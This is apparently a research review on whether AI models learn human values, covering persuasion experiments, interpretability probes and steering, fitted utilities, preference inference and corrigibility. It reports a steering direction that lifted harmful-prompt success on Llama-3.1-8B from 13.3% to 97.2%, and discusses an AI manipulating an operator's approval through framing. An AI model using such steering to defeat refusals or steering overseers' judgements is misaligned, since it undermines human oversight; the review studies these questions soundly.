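Persuasion might be a better test, because the persuader deals with real people and the result is a change in what they think or do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. They were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

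The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised support by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. The AI also beat 19 professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children competed against Claude Opus 4.6 to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

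Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the source of this advantage. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers slowed the AI down and limited it to messages of human length, its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared (the difference was 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

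The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from supplying more information, faster, and there is little sign that it understood its listeners better than the debaters did. If anything, the debaters' individual claims were more persuasive. After coaching, they made roughly four or five claims per conversation (calculated from the published increase) and still tied with the slowed-down AI. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims across all groups, human persuaders were 1.4 points ahead, but the confidence interval (−0.1 to 3.0) just includes zero. The AI still needs considerable competence to keep pace with elite debaters, because it has to find relevant points and respond to objections.

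The effects also faded. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

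Knowing what will persuade people also requires much less than knowing what is good for them. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people's sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. Training an AI to be persuasive would therefore reward it for learning which claims persuade people, with little pressure to learn which are true or whether people are better off believing them. Researchers could run a test closer to human values by telling participants afterwards which claims were false and asking whether they still held their new opinion.

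## Human values inside language models

A model that predicts moral judgements well may still have no simple internal representation of the values behind them. Several recent studies therefore look inside language models for directions or components that correspond to honesty, equality or moral goodness, then alter them to see whether behaviour changes. Researchers have found such directions fairly easily, but it is much less certain that these directions represent the intended concepts.

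### Finding a value and testing it

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, looked for ten values, including equality, courage and curiosity, in six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. To find curiosity, they began with 800 short texts, half about curiosity and half about unrelated things. GPT-4o scored each word from 0 to 6 for how strongly it evoked curiosity in its context. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict these scores from the activations, then kept the probe that did best on texts held back from training. Success on those texts rules out memorization, but the probe could simply have been detecting the word "curiosity", because the texts about curiosity came from sentences that all had to contain it.

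All ten probes were then run on texts about all ten values. The probes gave significantly higher scores to texts about their own value, so they were not just responding to talk about values in general.

The researchers then tried the probes on descriptions of concrete events. In their example, which never uses the word "curiosity", children find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it. The probes still gave higher scores to events that matched their value, so they weren't simply detecting the word for it. But a probe could still be responding to things that often accompany curiosity in stories, such as hidden objects.

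Finally, they steered the models by adding the probe's direction to the activations or subtracting it. They asked each model whether an event was relevant to the value, or which of two actions to take. Adding the direction made answers in line with the value more likely, and subtracting it made them less likely. The direction can therefore affect what the model does, but showing that the model relies on it without steering would require removing it and checking whether an ability suffers.

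Steering had no effect on how the models judged the abstract texts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors, but also note that the models were already nearly certain about these texts. That near-certainty seems sufficient to explain the result, because they had excluded the concrete events about which a model was nearly certain. If steering multiplies the odds of the answer "relevant" by seven, a probability of 50% rises to about 88%, but one of 99.9% rises only to about 99.99%.

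GPT-4o wrote many of the texts and supplied the training labels. As an outside check, ratings from three other language models agreed well with the probes. The study is therefore good evidence that small models share GPT-4o's concept of curiosity, but it could not detect a misunderstanding shared by language models.

### Steering through a correlated feature

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared the values a model expresses unprompted with those it expresses when instructed. They gave models 26,334 real user queries, with and without an instruction to prioritize a value such as stimulation. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. To find the value's direction in the model's activations, the researchers took the average activation over answers that expressed the value and subtracted the average over those that did not.

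Adding either kind of direction to Qwen2.5-7B raised its score for the corresponding value on a standard questionnaire with a six-point scale. Averaged across five languages, the increase was 1.74 points for the unprompted direction and 2.21 for the prompted one, although all the directions came from English text. The directions also had effects beyond the questionnaire. In a separate benchmark, adding the direction for power made the model seek power more, and adding the one for benevolence made it seek power less.

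The two kinds of direction overlap, and the parts they share resemble a known pattern in human values. In the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, ten basic values form a circle, with compatible values such as benevolence and universalism next to each other and conflicting ones such as benevolence and achievement on opposite sides. The shared parts matched the circle's four broad regions fairly well (*R*² of about 0.6 to 0.7), but the differences between the two kinds of direction did not. This suggests that the model has learned how values relate, though some of the pattern may come from how the answers were sorted, since an answer that expresses benevolence will often express universalism too.

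Han and colleagues subtracted the unprompted direction from the prompted one for each of the ten values. The results were similar, so they suspected that the difference represented a general tendency to follow instructions. When they added the average difference to Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of prompts meant to get harmful answers out of it rose from 13.3% to 97.2% in one test.

This is a clear case of steering through a correlated feature, because the prompted direction for benevolence also makes the model more obedient. Someone who had extracted only that direction, and found that it made the model act more benevolently, would have attributed the whole effect to benevolence. Even after Han and colleagues removed everything the prompted directions shared with the unprompted ones, the prompted directions still raised questionnaire scores by 1.62 points, most of their original effect.

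### What the labels cover

In *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (2026), Ma, Jiang and colleagues looked for values in attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. They trained a linear probe on each head for six qualities, including honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness. In Qwen3-8B, probes reached 80% accuracy on fewer than 3% of heads for any of those three.

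They then suppressed the 15% of heads with the most accurate probes and, separately, an equal number of random heads, because losing any 15% of its heads may harm a model. In Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing the honesty heads cut the share of answers that counted as honest from 61% to 14%, while suppressing random heads cut it to 41%. This is good evidence that the model uses the selected heads. The results for harmlessness were less consistent. On one of two benchmarks, suppressing random heads did more damage than suppressing the selected ones in two of the six models, though in one of these the difference was tiny. The heads for honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness also overlap, so suppressing the heads for one affected the others.

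The "honesty" in this study is really accuracy. The probes were trained on true and false answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, but someone who sincerely repeats a misconception is being honest. A probe learns whatever best separates its labelled examples, so these probes can separate true answers from false ones without showing whether the model distinguishes a mistake from a lie.

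*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a method called the Jacobian lens, which doesn't require researchers to choose the concepts in advance. It calculates how a small change in the activations at a given layer would affect the model's later output, averaged over a thousand prompts. This gives a direction for each item in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of a word. Moving the activations along a direction makes the model more likely to produce the corresponding word, immediately or later. Researchers can then list the words whose directions are most active while the model runs, including words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

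They used this in an experiment on ethical behaviour, training a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted. The directions for "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" became active in those situations, and removing them largely undid the improvement. This is stronger evidence that the directions control behaviour than if adding them had changed it, because the removal disrupted something the model was already using. But special training had put these representations there, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training produces them.

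In its basic form, the lens also misses concepts that don't correspond to a single vocabulary item, such as "what she would endorse on reflection". Anthropic reports that Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts when researchers blocked the representations the lens finds, so a value could influence this more automatic processing without showing up in the lens. And an active direction for "honest" means that the model is disposed to use the word, but the model may still apply it incorrectly.

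### Whether moral goodness has the right boundary

People call a deed, a sentence and a watch "good" for different reasons. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models distinguish these reasons. They wrote sentences about 17 actions, from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd, and made four versions of each, ranging from no grammatical errors to four or more. In a second set, the same actions occur near an object whose price varies, such as a $25 Casio or a $7,500 Omega on a nurse's wrist. An action's morality is therefore unrelated to grammar in the first set and to price in the second.

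Separate groups of people rated the first set of sentences for morality and for grammar, and the two sets of ratings were almost uncorrelated (*r* = 0.05). Many models' ratings were more strongly correlated, at 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to an ungrammatical sentence about paying for clean water.

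The table shows how closely some models' ratings of grammar and price followed the right answer, and how closely they followed people's *moral* ratings of the same actions. The moral columns should be near zero.

| Model | Grammar ratings: correlation with people's grammar ratings | Grammar ratings: correlation with morality | Price ratings: correlation with real price (log) | Price ratings: correlation with morality |
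|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

The models' moral ratings were much better, correlating at 0.91 to 0.99 with people's. They hardly varied with grammar or price, even though moral content distorted the models' judgements of both. This is fairly good news for anyone who wants to aim an AI at moral goodness, but the test may favour that result. The actions range from heroism to mass murder, while the prices depend on background details that a small model may not recognize. A test with slight moral differences and obvious price differences might show price distorting moral judgement.

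Cho and colleagues checked whether the models were just reacting to unusual sentences, since both crimes and grammatical errors are rare in text. They compared sentences that were equally predictable to Qwen2.5 7B at every level of grammar, and its moral and grammar ratings still correlated at 0.40. Model size barely affected the confusion. It also appeared inside models that had only been pretrained, so training on human preferences isn't needed to produce it. They suspect that it comes from the many uses of "good" in ordinary text. They did not see it in the behaviour of the large closed models.

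The evidence about price is weaker than the evidence about grammar, because no human participants rated the objects' prices. People might also value a clock less if it were displayed beside someone selling fake cancer medicine. The prompt's wording was "the value of the purchasable good", and a small model that hasn't learned what a brand of clock costs may respond to another meaning of "value" or "good".

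Cho and colleagues then looked for the confusion in the models' activations. They computed a moral direction by subtracting the average activation for 48 bad actions from the average for 48 good ones, and did the same for grammar and price with other examples. In Qwen2.5 7B, the test sentences' positions along the moral and grammar directions correlated at up to 0.75. For morality and price, the correlation was 0.37 in an early layer and −0.80 in a middle one. This change of sign is hard to reconcile with a single shared direction for everything good. These figures come from the layers with the strongest correlations, so they overstate the typical correlation.

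To test whether moral information was causing the errors, they altered the activations while the model gave its ratings. They first tried removing the moral direction *u*, a vector of length 1, by replacing each activation *x* with *x − (x·u)u*. This gave unreliable results, so they subtracted twice as much, which reverses the moral component. The correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings and people's then fell from 0.92 to 0.68. The correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer, and its grammar ratings improved when the change was made in the middle layers. Ratings of unrelated things, such as the size of animals, did not change consistently. This is good evidence that moral information was interfering with its judgements of price and grammar.

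The reversal also suggests that this model's moral concept is more complex than one direction. If that direction carried all the moral information, reversing it should have made the moral correlation strongly negative, but the correlation stayed at 0.68. The price ratings also suggest this. Suppose a rating equals *a* × price + *b* × morality, with price and morality unrelated. Changing *b* to −*b* leaves the correlation with price unchanged, and only bringing *b* closer to zero improves it. A likely explanation is that moral information also reaches the ratings by other routes and the reversed component cancelled part of it. If so, a developer who used the single direction as a target would be using only part of what the model represents about morality.

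These results also don't establish that the direction is accurate in unfamiliar cases. Cho and colleagues checked it against people's ratings of the 464 moral scenarios that Schröder and colleagues drew on, but in their original wording. A direction's scores can match those ratings well and still fail to change when "wrongfully" convicted prisoners become "rightfully" convicted ones. Testing the direction on the reworded scenarios would be easy and informative.

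### Preferences that resemble a utility function

A model can represent what people value and still favour different outcomes itself. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied what models favour by asking 23 of them to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number for how much the model favours it. Each utility has a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*, and the chance that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

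*P* = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ)/√(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* has a mean 1 higher than *y* and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 92% of the time.

The fitted utilities accounted for choices better in larger models. Cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1% in the largest models. In larger models, a linear probe on the activations for an outcome predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did, which suggests that these models represent how much they favour an outcome in a simple way. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow, and that the content of these systems can be alarming. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

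Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object in *Incoherent Values?* that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote six variations of each, three with less of what makes the outcome good or bad and three with more. They then had models choose between each of the seven versions and 30 other statements. A model with coherent preferences should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 met this condition in 41.3% of comparisons, and in 58.6% when it could reason first. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did better in both cases (54.1% and 74.3%).

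These percentages measure coherence only indirectly, because a single small dip counts as a failure and a model that never chooses any of the seven versions passes. Still, the results are evidence against the claim that coherence simply increases with size. The two studies are compatible, because a utility function can predict preferences between new pairs of familiar outcomes well and still fail when the outcomes change.

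It is also uncertain whether these preferences control anything beyond the choices that reveal them. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option in over 60% of open-ended questions. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they favour. They first fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their entry won.

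Other models judged the entries without seeing the promised outcome. Entries written for a favoured outcome beat entries written for a disfavoured one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, since entries written after an appeal to try hard won 76.8% of the time. Promising to fund something harmful made the work worse, so the models did respond to some consequences. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's coherent choices are not evidence that its preferences motivate it in other settings. Their experiment supports this for effort on writing tasks, but doesn't test whether preferences affect which plan an agent chooses.

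*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites further work that compared models' stated preferences with their actual choices and found only moderate coherence.

Similar problems arise when a model has to estimate what somebody else wants. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) studied models that read a description of a person's preferences and estimate how much she would pay for things. If she would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, she should be equally happy with the first item or with the second plus $10. The paper found that no single utility function could faithfully reproduce the models' answers. A developer who wanted an AI to serve this person's preferences would get a different target depending on which question the model answered.

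## Values, goals and agency: whether the evidence fixes what they are

An AI's concept of an electron is right or wrong because there are electrons to compare it with. Some researchers doubt that a learner can observe anything that would make its concepts of values, goals or corrigibility right or wrong in the same way. If they are right, a model could predict every choice a person will ever make, and the data would still not determine what she wants.

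### A slice of cake

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the formal argument for this doubt. It treats a person's behaviour as the product of two hidden parts. A *reward function* *R* scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. A *planner* *p*, which contains all the person's skill, biases and weaknesses, turns the reward function into a *policy* *π*, a rule for what the person does in every situation. An observer sees only the policy and has to work out the planner and the reward function from it, but any pair with *p*(*R*) = *π* fits.

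Suppose a woman who says she is dieting eats a slice of cake at a party. Here are three pairs that fit:

| Planner | Reward | What a helpful machine would do |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option, but gives in to cake at parties | 1 for declining, 0 for eating | Keep cake away from her |
| Always picks the best option | 1 for eating, 0 for declining | Bring more cake |
| Eats the cake whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing in particular |

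Watching her for longer doesn't help. Suppose she also refuses cake at lunch, joins a gym, and says the next morning that she regrets the party. The second explanation still fits if her reward function also gives 1 for refusing cake at lunch, joining the gym and saying she regrets the party, since speaking is an action too. Every possible reward function fits, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces exactly what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so better prediction cannot narrow the choice.

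They also cite a limit on how well a machine can do given this ignorance. Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss. For example, if a machine tosses a coin to decide whether to hide the cake or serve it, it will be wrong half the time whichever she wants, and no other rule does better in the worst case.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual preference for the simplest theory that fits doesn't help here, even if one measures simplicity by program length (Kolmogorov complexity). A short program can turn any fitting pair into the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But another short program can turn the policy into a pair like the second one ("reward whatever she does") or the third ("do what she does and ignore the reward"), so those two are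 about as simple as any fitting pair can be.

The intended explanation probably needs more information, because it has to specify where her wishes end and her mistakes begin. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the policy takes a million bits, the third pair 100 more, and the intended pair 10,000 more. A simplicity rule that halves a theory's probability for each extra bit would make the third pair 2⁹⁹⁰⁰ times as probable as the intended one. Armstrong and Mindermann do not prove that the intended pair is more complex, but they point to how intricate human biases are, how much people disagree about which choices are rational, and how long philosophers and economists have failed to find a simple formula. The argument may not hold if the brain really does contain something like separate wishes and planning, because the shortest program for her behaviour may then already include them,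 and the intended pair would need few extra bits.

Even then, choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward function would not settle whether she wants to lose weight or gain it. Every pair has a counterpart that produces the same behavior, in which the reward function has the opposite sign and the planner reverses it again before acting. In the counterpart, the woman wants to gain weight, sabotages herself by dieting, and ate the cake when the sabotage lapsed. The extra reversal takes only a few bits to describe, and which version is shorter can depend on the programming language.

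### What other people's judgements add

Nobody would take that explanation seriously, and people often agree about which of their friends' choices are lapses. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* that they did not get from observation alone. These are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational.

An AI trained on human text can learn a great deal about these assumptions, because people often write about their own and others' motives, excuses and regrets. A model that has read thousands of accounts of broken diets should be able to predict that most readers will call the cake a lapse. This is a good reason to think an AI could learn how people attribute wishes to each other. But those attributions are also behaviour, and someone still has to decide whether the AI should treat them as evidence of what the dieter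 wants.

That decision might be fairly simple, such as trusting what people calmly say about their own aims unless they have a reason to lie. Armstrong and Mindermann hope a few such assumptions will be enough, and say their result is no reason for despair. Choosing the assumptions is harder when the judges disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Miller's finding that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another study's finding that people's answers about their own values can change with the order of the questions.

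Examining how a person or machine reaches a decision can also rule out explanations. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her cards are very strong, but he bets as though his are stronger, and she calls. She may want his money and expect to win because her cards are strong. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by losing, and expect to lose because he seems confident. If Alice were a computer program, anyone could tell which explanation was right by checking whether the program estimates her chances of winning from her cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when those chances are high or low.

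This works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance. Brains and neural networks don't come with labels, so researchers have to establish what each part represents, which they try to do with probes and interventions. If they succeed, they can distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour.

### Concepts that depend on the mind that holds them

Yudkowsky questions which concepts an AI will have. Wentworth, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), traces most of their disagreement to whether human concepts can be translated faithfully into the terms an advanced AI uses. Wentworth thinks they probably can, but gives Yudkowsky about a 10–20% chance of being basically right. Yudkowsky replied in a comment that it depends on the kind of concept. He expects human and AI concepts to overlap noticeably when they are used purely to predict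 the natural world, less when they concern actions and what one can do with things, and least when they are *reflective*, meaning that their boundaries depend partly on the mind that holds them. He considers both corrigibility and human values heavily reflective.

Yudkowsky's example of the first kind is "electron". Whether something is an electron doesn't depend on who is asking, and keeping track of electrons is very useful for predicting chemistry well. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI.

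"Easy to understand" is different, because ease depends on the reader as well as the text. An AI that never experiences effort might sort problems by which of its methods work on them and have no general concept of ease, although Yudkowsky concedes that the concept may be general enough for the AI to have a counterpart. A good reply is that what twelve-year-olds find easy to understand is a fact about them, which an AI needs to predict if it has to teach them. A concept that is reflective for the people who use it can describe an ordinary fact about the environment for an AI that studies those people. Similarly, one commenter says that humans could learn what an alien species finds easy, or what it values, without using the mental machinery with which they reflect on themselves.

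"Corrigible" is harder. Suppose an AI asks its operator to approve a plan and can describe it truthfully in two ways. It can foresee that she will agree if it mentions the savings first and refuse if it mentions the risks first. To decide which description leaves her free to correct it, the AI needs a view about how it influences her and which answer counts as really hers. Text about people who accept correction will help, but few of those people could predict their supervisor's answer to every possible wording.

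The line between reflective concepts and others is not sharp. Asked for examples, one commenter listed "marriage" with "apple" and "gluon" as concepts that are not reflective. Another objected that after a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say the couple had never been married, while a neighbour might say they had. People manage to talk to each other despite such differences, so a different commenter asked how much larger the difference between people and AI has to be before it causes serious trouble. Nobody in the discussion gave a definite answer.

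The most direct reply to Yudkowsky is that anything that depends on what goes on inside people also affects what they do. Another commenter argues that people resemble agents closely enough that predicting them takes little computation if they are treated as pursuing goals. Efficient models of human affairs should therefore contain human values as fairly explicit variables. This seems right for values that regularly affect behaviour. The same commenter sees no reason to expect the AI's own values to resemble the human values it represents.

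Wentworth answers a similar argument by imagining an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields, an extreme case like his simulation of a person's molecules. He doesn't consider such an AI likely, but it could pass an exam without using any human concept, by predicting which sounds or marks would lead the examiner to award points. If its developers asked it to run a company in a way they would accept, it could also predict their approval. A commenter argues that when nobody is there to approve or object, the AI has to calculate what people *would* accept from some stand-in it learned during training, and that this stand-in may match human approval only in situations where a real person was responding.

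Real systems have to summarize, which makes human concepts more useful to them. Another objection is that an AI whose concepts had nothing in common with ours could not learn about electrons from our books either. Neither point removes the problem of the missing overseer, which affects any system whose concept of approval is accurate only in familiar cases. Yudkowsky separately worries about whether developers can aim an AI at a concept even if it has the right one, and he guesses that more of the disagreement is about this.

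### What counts as an agent

To understand agency, an AI would have to learn, among other things, which systems are agents. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand one otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it intended with probability 0.75 and slides the other way with probability 0.25. If it tries to go right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.30.

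Now suppose experimenters change the set-up so that the cheese is usually on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. If it switches to going left, its choices depend on their consequences, and it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm that uses such experiments to work out which variables in a system are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve. They apply the same test to less obvious cases:

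| System | What changes | Does its behaviour adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| A rock that happens to block a pipe | The pipe is wider | No |
| A thermostat | The heater now cools the room | No |
| A thermostat and its designers | The heater now cools the room | Yes, they would have built it differently |
| A trained network with fixed weights | Its actions have new effects | Generally no |
| The same network and its training process | Its actions have new effects | Yes |
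| A person who hears about the change | Her actions have new effects | Usually yes |

The rock is included because it is a counterexample to some rival definitions. Under one of them, a system is an agent if its behaviour can be described very briefly in terms of a goal. The rock would qualify, because it behaves exactly as it would if its goal were to stop the water. The thermostat and the trained network show that whether something counts as an agent can depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, since simple agents often get much of their direction from whatever made them.

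*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the answer also depends on how one writes the model down. In an example with the same structure as the mouse's, the algorithm finds an agent only if the diagram has separate variables for the rules that govern each part, even though the models with and without those variables are essentially the same. The paper instead proposes a measure of how goal-directed a system is, based on how well one can predict its behaviour by assuming that it pursues a certain goal.

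Even a successful experiment doesn't fully solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. A mouse that follows the cheese may like cheese, or it may hate cheese and reliably choose the worst option for itself. In either case, it would adapt to the change in the same way. The test can show that the mouse's decision depends on where the cheese is, but concluding that the mouse likes cheese still requires assuming that agents generally act to get what they want.

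The case that agency is a natural concept is fairly good, at least for central examples. Attributing goals to people, animals and companies is a compact way to predict what they will do in new circumstances, so many kinds of learner have a reason to acquire the concept. The case is weaker for borderline examples, which matter for AI. Suppose a company runs a model whose weights are fixed during use, and repeatedly retrains it on the results. Switching off the model stops the agent if the agent is only the model, but if the agent includes the retraining process, that process may soon produce a replacement with the same aims.

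### Whether corrigibility has a natural boundary

According to Wentworth, one of Yudkowsky's hopes is that corrigibility will prove natural enough to translate even into the concepts of a very alien AI. This would help because an AI that reliably accepted correction would not need a complete account of human values. The most basic requirements of corrigibility, such as not preventing people from switching the AI off, seem simple, but an AI can meet all of them and still control what its overseers will want to correct.

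Armstrong and Mindermann's framework shows why manipulation is difficult to define. Suppose an AI shows someone a series of advertisements, and afterwards she buys things she previously avoided. She may still be rational and now want those things, or her wishes may be unchanged and the advertisements may have interfered with her ability to act on them. Her behaviour is consistent with both explanations, but the AI has manipulated her only if the second is true.

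On one proposed definition, an AI overrides a person's wishes when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves those wishes badly. To apply this definition, the AI has to know what she wants, so corrigibility depends on part of the problem it was supposed to avoid. The definition also has no neutral baseline, so an AI that could have made her more rational but did not has also overridden her wishes. An AI that used this definition might therefore conclude that it should take decisions away from an irrational person for her own good, which is close to the opposite of corrigibility.

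This suggests that corrigibility is clear in central cases but vague in borderline ones, and that a capable AI would often have to act in borderline cases because it can foresee how its words will affect people. A better definition may still exist.

### Understanding a decision theory and following one

Researchers can test part of a model's understanding of agency by asking it about decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. The hard cases involve agents that reason alike. Suppose two copies of an AI each have to cooperate or defect without communicating. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. *Causal decision theory* recommends defecting, because neither copy's choice causes the other's, and defecting earns a copy one more point whatever the other does. *Evidential decision theory* recommends cooperating,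 because a copy that cooperates has strong evidence that the other will too, and both get more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

In 2024, Oesterheld and co-authors introduced DTBench, a benchmark on such problems. According to Epoch AI, 407 of its multiple-choice questions have objectively correct answers, and random guessing scores 40% on them. Another 130 ask about attitudes, such as which choice the model itself recommends, and have no correct answer. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of the questions with correct answers right, so this part of agency is clearly learnable.

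Models do less well when the right answer is in dispute. Cooper and colleagues also had models rate 1,461 arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk, and compared their ratings with those of experts. The best models remain well below what the experts' agreement with each other suggests is possible. A single researcher supplied or contributed to nearly all the expert ratings, so a high score partly measures how well a model predicts her judgement, although experts who rated the same arguments agreed more with each other than with the models.

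No score on the 407 questions tells us how a model will act, because a model can know exactly what both theories recommend and follow either one. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play a similar game, and told them how alike they and the other player were on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six of the models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a similarity of 80%, but its cooperation fell back to zero above that. (They took only ten samples for each setting, so the exact percentages are rough.)

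Models that reason evidentially can still reach different conclusions, because a similarity score does not specify what the other player does when it acts differently. Suppose the other player makes the same choice as the model with probability *b*. If it defects the rest of the time, the average payoff is 2*b* for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so cooperating is better when *b* exceeds 50%. If it makes the opposite choice the rest of the time, the average payoff for defecting is 3 − 2*b*, so cooperating is better only when *b* exceeds 75%. Kundu and colleagues found models that made each assumption, though the first was much more common.

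Some of the models' behaviour had little to do with either theory. Some models cooperated less when the score described differences instead of similarities, and two responded even to scores that were random noise. Kundu and colleagues also cite evaluations by Anthropic in which more capable models were more favourable to evidential decision theory, a trend that Oesterheld and co-authors had found earlier. This could mean that better reasoners tend to agree, or that developers train their leading models on similar text.

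An informal test of language models raises the same question. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take a closed box alone or also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected the player to leave the second box. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, by jacktlab, found that every model tested would take only the closed box. But in early trials, the models seemed less willing to cooperate with a copy of themselves, although that problem has a similar structure. One commenter suggested that the answers partly echo the LessWrong forum, noting that some models called the predictor "Omega", the name used there.

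### What people would value on reflection

"The dieter's values" could mean at least three things. Her behaviour suggests she values cake. She says she values losing weight. After long reflection, she might decide that she had wanted to lose weight only because of a cruel remark, and that she would rather enjoy her food. An AI can observe what she does and says, but nobody has ever completed an ideal process of reflection, so the training data contain no examples of its result.

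One commenter on Wentworth's essay still expects AI systems to represent something like this result, though with less confidence than for present values. People's values often change in predictable ways as they grow up and think more. When someone struggles to explain what she would want if she were more consistent, it also helps a predictor to know what she is trying to express. The commenter compares this to predicting students' mistakes on a math problem, which is easier for someone who knows the correct answer.

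The comparison works only if there is a correct answer, or at least a limited set of acceptable ones. Another participant in the discussion thinks there is neither, because what people say they want and what they would endorse after reflection do not form a coherent system that extends to very unfamiliar circumstances. It is also much easier to predict what somebody will say during a week of careful thought than to know where a thousand years of it would lead.

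In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith explains why there may be no single answer. He sees philosophy partly as a way of deciding how to apply familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases, which is the human version of generalizing out of distribution. A common method is to revise general principles and judgements about particular cases in light of each other until they fit together, a result philosophers call *reflective equilibrium*.

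His example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. Suppose someone believes that it is, but that it would be wrong to experiment on any human being without consent, however limited that person's mental abilities. She also believes that only mental abilities matter morally, not species. These beliefs conflict because some pigs may have greater mental abilities than some people. She can resolve the conflict by giving up her view of pigs, her principle about species, or her belief about human beings, though most people would find the last option much worse. Each choice leads to a consistent set of views. Her present beliefs need not determine which choice she makes, and it may depend on which argument she hears first.

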